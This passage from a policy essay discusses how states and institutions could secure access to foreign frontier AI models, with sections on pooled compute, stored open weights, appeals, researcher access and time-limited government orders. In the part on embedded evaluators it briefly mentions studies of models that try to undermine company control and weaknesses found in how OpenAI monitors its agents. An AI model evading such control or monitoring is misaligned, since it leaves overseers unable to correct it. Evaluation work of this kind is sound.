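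A state can make its threat more believable by making it smaller. It could bar a provider from government contracts, suspend one product instead of all of them, or exclude one company while its rivals stay. If France threatened to ban Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have to take the threat seriously because French firms could turn to OpenAI.

Competition between companies doesn't help against the US government, however, because both companies obey it. Threatening to ban the model would hardly have helped France in June, because France was complaining about losing access to it. Anthropic wanted to restore access too, so punishing the company would have achieved nothing.

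Pressure on the home state has to come from something it wants. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that Europe secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Europe also has leverage that Chile lacks, because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI developers need. But restricting the machines would cost ASML sales and invite retaliation, so the threat probably works better as a deterrent than as a routine bargaining tool.

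The home state can also demand concessions in return for access. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other states to face similar demands. A dependent state may therefore lose some control over its foreign policy even if it never loses access.

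### GPS and Galileo

Friendly governments have faced this problem before with satellite navigation. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although it had been allied with Washington for decades. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

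Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial leads even allies to build duplicates, because no assurance is fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to private companies, which also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. Europe built Galileo partly out of fear of denial and partly for industrial reasons. That denial was only a possibility, whereas in June 2026 the United States cut its allies off.

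The Galileo precedent explains why allies want their own frontier models, but it is weaker evidence that they can build them. Navigation satellites launched ten years ago are still useful, while a frontier model falls well behind within a year. Frontier training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, so a developer that spent $100 million one year would have to spend about $1.2 billion two years later to keep up. Navigation users also didn't have to give up GPS to use Galileo, because a phone can use both signals together, whereas a hospital that switches from Fable to a weaker European model loses some capability.

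European researchers disagreed about what to do, for much the same reason. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Röttger thought Europe would not manage to compete with models such as Mythos. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. The sceptics seem to be right about the next few years, but their argument is weaker over a longer period, in which Europe could build large data centres and expand its electricity supply.

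### What other states can afford

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) examines India and the United Arab Emirates and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China. The cost depends largely on what a state wants to control. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Running a finished model costs far less than training one.

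Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture of measures. Their costs are rough orders of magnitude:

| Measure | Cost | What it does if a foreign model disappears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Mostly diplomatic | May prevent the cutoff or give warning | The home state can break its promise |
| Domestic computers for running models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keep government and essential services running | They need a model to run, and foreign chips |
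| Retained open weights | Small, beyond the computers above | Provide a model nobody can withdraw | The copy ages |
| Pooled regional capacity | Shared among members | Gives small states more computing than they could buy alone | Members have to agree on who comes first |

*Guaranteed access* would resemble agreements between countries on energy supplies. The home state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt their essential services and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. The United States already has a programme that could include such terms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes how American firms can compete for federal support to sell bundles of AI technology abroad, and warns that the programme's success may depend on whether it satisfies foreign demands for sovereignty. A buyer could insist that the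 bundle include guaranteed access.

A guarantee would probably have helped in June, when officials acted in a hurry and may not have thought much about allied hospitals. It would help much less if Washington wanted to pressure a particular country. June may have been an aberration, and the models came back within three weeks. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they know it works, which is plausible, though one case isn't enough to establish it.

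*Domestic computers* let a state run models for its ministries, power grid and hospitals under its own law. Britain, one of the better-placed dependent states, has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and its public AI capacity grew about tenfold within a year. Yet its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what one frontier training cluster needs. Isambard-AI can run useful models and train modest ones, but Britain still lost access to Fable and Mythos along with everyone else.

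*Retained open weights* give the state models to run on those computers. The state should store its own copy, because a foreign government can shut down a download site or hosting service as easily as an API. The US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing future ones. A country that relies on being able to download the latest model may therefore depend on foreign governments for both its main supply and its fallback.

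A state that has stored a model also needs the chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3. Staff also have to practise switching to the stored model before an emergency. It would handle routine work such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, but it wouldn't replace Mythos.

*Pooled capacity* spreads the expense. If ten states split the cost of a $4 billion cluster equally, each would pay $400 million. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while xAI's Colossus 2 data centre alone has some 550,000. The EU would still import its chips. Members of a pool would also depend on one another, so they would need to agree in advance whose hospitals could use the computers first if a cyberattack hit several countries at once.

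*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more ambitious pool, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Allies would help build the models instead of asking for access afterwards. But the United States would lead the project, and access to advanced chips would be a key incentive for joining, so allies would still depend on the United States unless the agreement gave them votes or their own copies of the weights.

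States without a frontier developer still need ordinary security work. Attackers who use AI still mostly get in through unpatched software and stolen or default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money gains more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model.

Chile already has a government-backed project, Latam-GPT, listed in the CNAS index. It can't afford to train a rival to Mythos, but it could probably afford to store a good open model, keep enough computers in the country to run it, and let essential businesses such as banks use it in an emergency. If the American models became unavailable again on a Friday evening, the engineer could return to work on Monday with a weaker model.

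## Rules that would bind those who control access

A stored open model could keep a Chilean bank working after a cutoff, but the bank still wouldn't know why it lost access or how to object. Some proposals would keep access controls but limit the discretion of whoever operates them. Critics object to API control partly because each provider decides alone and doesn't have to answer to the people it affects. These proposals address both concerns.

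Suppose a hospital in Valparaíso uses an American model to sort security alerts and draft discharge letters, and one night the model stops responding. The provider may have closed the account because a filter wrongly flagged the hospital's security work as an attack. It may have cut off the hospital's software vendor because one of the provider's rivals had bought it. Or the US government may have ordered the provider to stop serving foreigners. The hospital has the same problem in each case, but a different person would have to explain the decision and be able to reverse it.

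### What a provider would owe its customers

The simplest limit is for the provider to publish its criteria for granting access, so that customers can tell whether it followed them. Kembery and colleagues suggest that companies add "Responsible Access Policies" to their existing safety policies, promising to offer certain kinds of access only after judging them low-risk. Detailed criteria could help attackers, but a company can publish the rule, such as a ban on testing other people's systems, and keep its detection methods secret.

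Customers also need a way to use the criteria. A law could require providers to tell customers which rule they broke, and to warn them before closing their accounts unless delay would be dangerous. Someone who didn't make the decision would then review it, and the customer could take the result to an outside arbitrator. An EU regulation of 2019 did much of this for online marketplaces, which had to give a business reasons, and normally 30 days' notice, before closing its account. That regulation usually wouldn't cover API providers, because selling a model's answers is a different kind of service. As of December 2026, providers mostly hear appeals themselves, and the main frontier AI laws don't give customers a right to an outside appeal.

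Such duties cost money, and critics object that large firms can afford them more easily. Whether that is true depends on the type of cost. If a provider closes 100,000 accounts a month, 5% of the customers appeal, and each review takes half an hour, it needs 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time reviewers. A start-up that closes 1,000 accounts needs only 25 hours, so this cost grows with the business. The cost of an outside audit doesn't scale in the same way. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.01% of it, but one with $50 million would spend 4%. Lawmakers could therefore require every provider to give reasons and hear appeals, but require audits only of large ones. Cautious customers may still prefer a big company, as websites did after the GDPR.

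### Rivals and safety refusals

A duty not to discriminate would let a provider refuse customers for reasons such as safety or a shortage of capacity, but not because they compete with it. Anthropic cut off Windsurf mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying it, so Windsurf would have had a fairly good case under such a rule. The duty would address the worry that developers with products to sell will make the wrong decisions about access. General competition law sometimes forbids dominant firms from refusing to supply customers, but no frontier provider is clearly dominant.

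But a rival may also be dangerous. It could have weak security, or use the model's answers to train its own model. A judge who ordered Anthropic to supply Mythos to a careless competitor might put thousands of other companies at risk.

An arbitrator could check whether the provider treated similar applicants alike without judging how dangerous the model is. Suppose 60 security firms with comparable safeguards apply for a restricted model. The provider accepts 40 of the 50 that don't compete with it but only 2 of the 10 that do. It would have to explain why it accepted 80% of one group and 20% of the other. With so few competitors, the explanation might be innocent, but the arbitrator would know which applications to review.

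While a dispute is pending, a refusal based on safety should stand, because a mistaken grant could arm an attacker and nobody could undo the damage, but supply should continue if the provider cites only a commercial reason. A provider could still adopt a safety test so strict that only its own product passes. The arbitrator would then need technical experts to help decide whether a less restrictive test would be safe enough.

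### Access for researchers

Customers can complain only about what they notice. Independent researchers could check whether a provider's claims about its models and safeguards are true, but they need the provider's permission to look closely. Shevlane suggested that governments require providers to give a minimum level of access to outsiders who study how models work internally.

This doesn't require handing over the weights. In one of his arrangements, a researcher writes a program that analyses the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. In another, approved researchers get deeper access and promise not to reveal anything that would help someone copy the model.

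*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposes accrediting researchers for their expertise, independence and ability to keep secrets. Accredited researchers would have a legal right to access the models, perhaps through a special API run by a third party. The law would also protect them from lawsuits and retaliation for honest work. Without that protection, a researcher might stick to a safe checklist instead of looking for faults nobody expects. Volkswagen exploited predictable tests by building cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

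Outside evaluators' independence depends on who decides whom to hire and how much to pay them, which questions they may ask, what they may see, and what happens to the results. A company that controls only access still has a veto in practice. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act lets the Commission send experts into a provider, but academics can't demand entry on their own.

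### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic was the first to act, and by 15 October it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

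Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR doesn't say in its summaries whether the embedded staff worked on the reviews. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it easier to turn down money from the companies it examines.

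OpenAI chose temporary pilots, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors in mid-November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

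Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and that Transluce can see only what OpenAI approves. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's objections are consistent with the published terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

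They are still an improvement. After the July attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks of testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents, during which they found several new weaknesses. But an invited evaluator depends on the company's cooperation and, unlike a court, cannot compel evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

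Amodei cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that it works because of three things his plan leaves out: the bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, the supervisor can move from a question to a warning and then to an order, and as a last step the supervisor can stop something, such as the sale of a product.

Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors. A supervisor could block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Companies could agree to this by contract before any law required it. In the nineteenth century, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house that could suspend or expel members. But these powers would help only if supervisors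 used them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers.

Even a supervisor with that authority would do little to help the hospital. Supervisors would ask whether a model is safe, not whether the company treated a customer fairly, and the evaluators at Anthropic can't see the customer data they would need to judge fairness.

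### Government orders with reasons and an end date

Governments can also restrict access without publishing criteria or offering an appeal, as Commerce did in June.

A better procedure would start with a published standard, such as how much a weakness in a model's safeguards adds to what attackers can already do. The official who signs an order would have to explain in writing how the model meets that standard and put any secret evidence in a separate annex. The order would exempt essential services unless they were part of the danger, and would expire after a fixed time unless a judge extended it.

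American surveillance law already lets officials act in an emergency before a court approves. The attorney general can authorize secret surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court's judges can read classified evidence in private.

A 14-day limit would have ended the June order on the 26th, the day Lutnick let some American institutions use Mythos again. To keep blocking foreign hospitals after that, he would have had to convince a judge. Congress would have to change the export statute to allow this kind of review. It could also let courts finish a case after the government withdraws the order, so that a suit like Legion's could still lead to a ruling.

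With a time limit on withdrawal orders, a dangerous model might come back if officials couldn't prepare their case in time. This risk supports letting judges grant short extensions, but it is a poor reason to let an order last indefinitely. The EU's procedure already provides for stated reasons, a right to respond and court review. The United States has no comparable rules for ordering a provider to withdraw a hosted model.

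### Giving the decision to someone else

All these rules leave the first decision about who gets access with the provider or the government. Shevlane's central repository would give that decision to a separate body, which would also check that users comply with the terms it sets. He intended it for small companies and research groups that can't afford to run such a system themselves. Leading developers would be reluctant to hand over their weights, and storing them all in one place would attract thieves. A more practical version might leave the weights with the developers and have the body decide only who qualifies. The hospital could then prove its identity once and use the approval with several providers. Cloud platforms come closest to this today, but developers on them still set their own policies.

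A neutral body that decided access for all providers would be a new concentration of power. Suppose three providers each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All three would refuse the same honest applicant only once in 8,000 cases (0.05³ = 0.000125). A single body with the same error rate would shut out one honest applicant in 20. Real providers share many of the same worries, so their mistakes overlap and the difference is smaller. But a single body would still need a much better appeals process than any one company has.

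A state could instead require a licence to offer frontier models and make fair access a condition of the licence. This gives officials a strong sanction, but also a way to punish a company they dislike. China requires companies to register many public chatbots before launch, and its rules cover political content as well as safety.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes spreading the authority among several private regulators. A government commission would license them, and each AI developer could choose one or opt out. The regulator would set safety and security standards, audit the developer every year and certify it if it passed. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits by victims over harm that someone else caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Victims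 could still sue if a model escaped during the developer's own testing.

Developers might pick the most lenient regulator. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. This threat may be hard to carry out if one regulator oversees most of the industry. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator might also depend on one or two of them for its income. To protect regulators' independence, Ball suggests making their staff sell any investments in AI companies and limiting how many staff may come from the industry.

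Ball, who later joined OpenAI, offers this as an alternative to leaving safety standards to lawsuits. He argues that judges and juries lack the expertise, that victims tend to sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one, and that only about half of the compensation reaches them. He compares AI to railways, telephones and electricity, whose suppliers aren't normally liable for their customers' crimes. But telephone and electricity companies generally must also serve anyone who pays, on reasonable terms, and Ball doesn't propose that duty for AI.

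Ball's framework would give providers less to fear from lawsuits, and so less reason to drop the hospital as a customer if its security work looked suspicious. But if a criminal used a certified model to attack the hospital, the hospital would usually have no claim against the developer. The private regulators also would not hear its complaint about a closed account, because Ball wants them to focus on injury and property damage.

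| Proposal | Premise it answers | Main cost | Closest version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, reasons and appeal | Providers don't have to answer to customers | Staff to review cases | Providers' own rules and appeals |
| No discrimination against rivals | Providers decide alone, with products to sell | Disputes over what counts as a safety reason | General competition law |
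| Access for researchers and evaluators | Providers don't have to answer to outsiders | Risk of leaks | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Limits on government orders | The same premises, applied to the state | Orders may expire too early | The EU's procedure |
| Shared repository | Providers decide alone | One mistake applies everywhere | Cloud platforms, in part |
| Licensing | Providers decide alone | Officials can misuse the sanction | China's registration rules |
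| Private regulators | Providers don't have to answer for safety | Regulators may depend on their clients | Outside auditors, in part |

### The hospital's weekend

No law sets the following deadlines, but they would be reasonable for a hospital that had registered in advance as an essential service.

If a filter caused the cutoff, the provider would tell the hospital on Friday night which rule the hospital seemed to have broken. It would block only the security requests, so the hospital could keep producing discharge letters. An employee of the provider would review the case by Saturday night and could restore full access. If the employee refused, an outside arbitrator would decide by Tuesday. At present, the hospital would have to wait for the provider's own appeals team.

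If the provider wanted to stop supplying the hospital's software company, it would have to give the company 90 days' notice and a reason, so service should continue on Friday. The company would have to pass the warning on to the hospital, because the hospital has no contract with the provider. An arbitrator could order the provider to continue supply during a dispute.

If the US government ordered the cutoff, the provider could do no more than tell the hospital about the order. The Commerce Department would have to publish its reasons, and an official on duty could exempt the hospital by Saturday night. Chile's health ministry could support a request for an exemption but not grant one. If the official refused, an American judge would have to review the order within 14 days. Under the June order, foreign customers waited almost three weeks and had no right to an answer.

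Even with these rules, the hospital might have no model until Saturday night. Until then, it would need a stored model for the alerts, and its doctors could write the discharge letters themselves.
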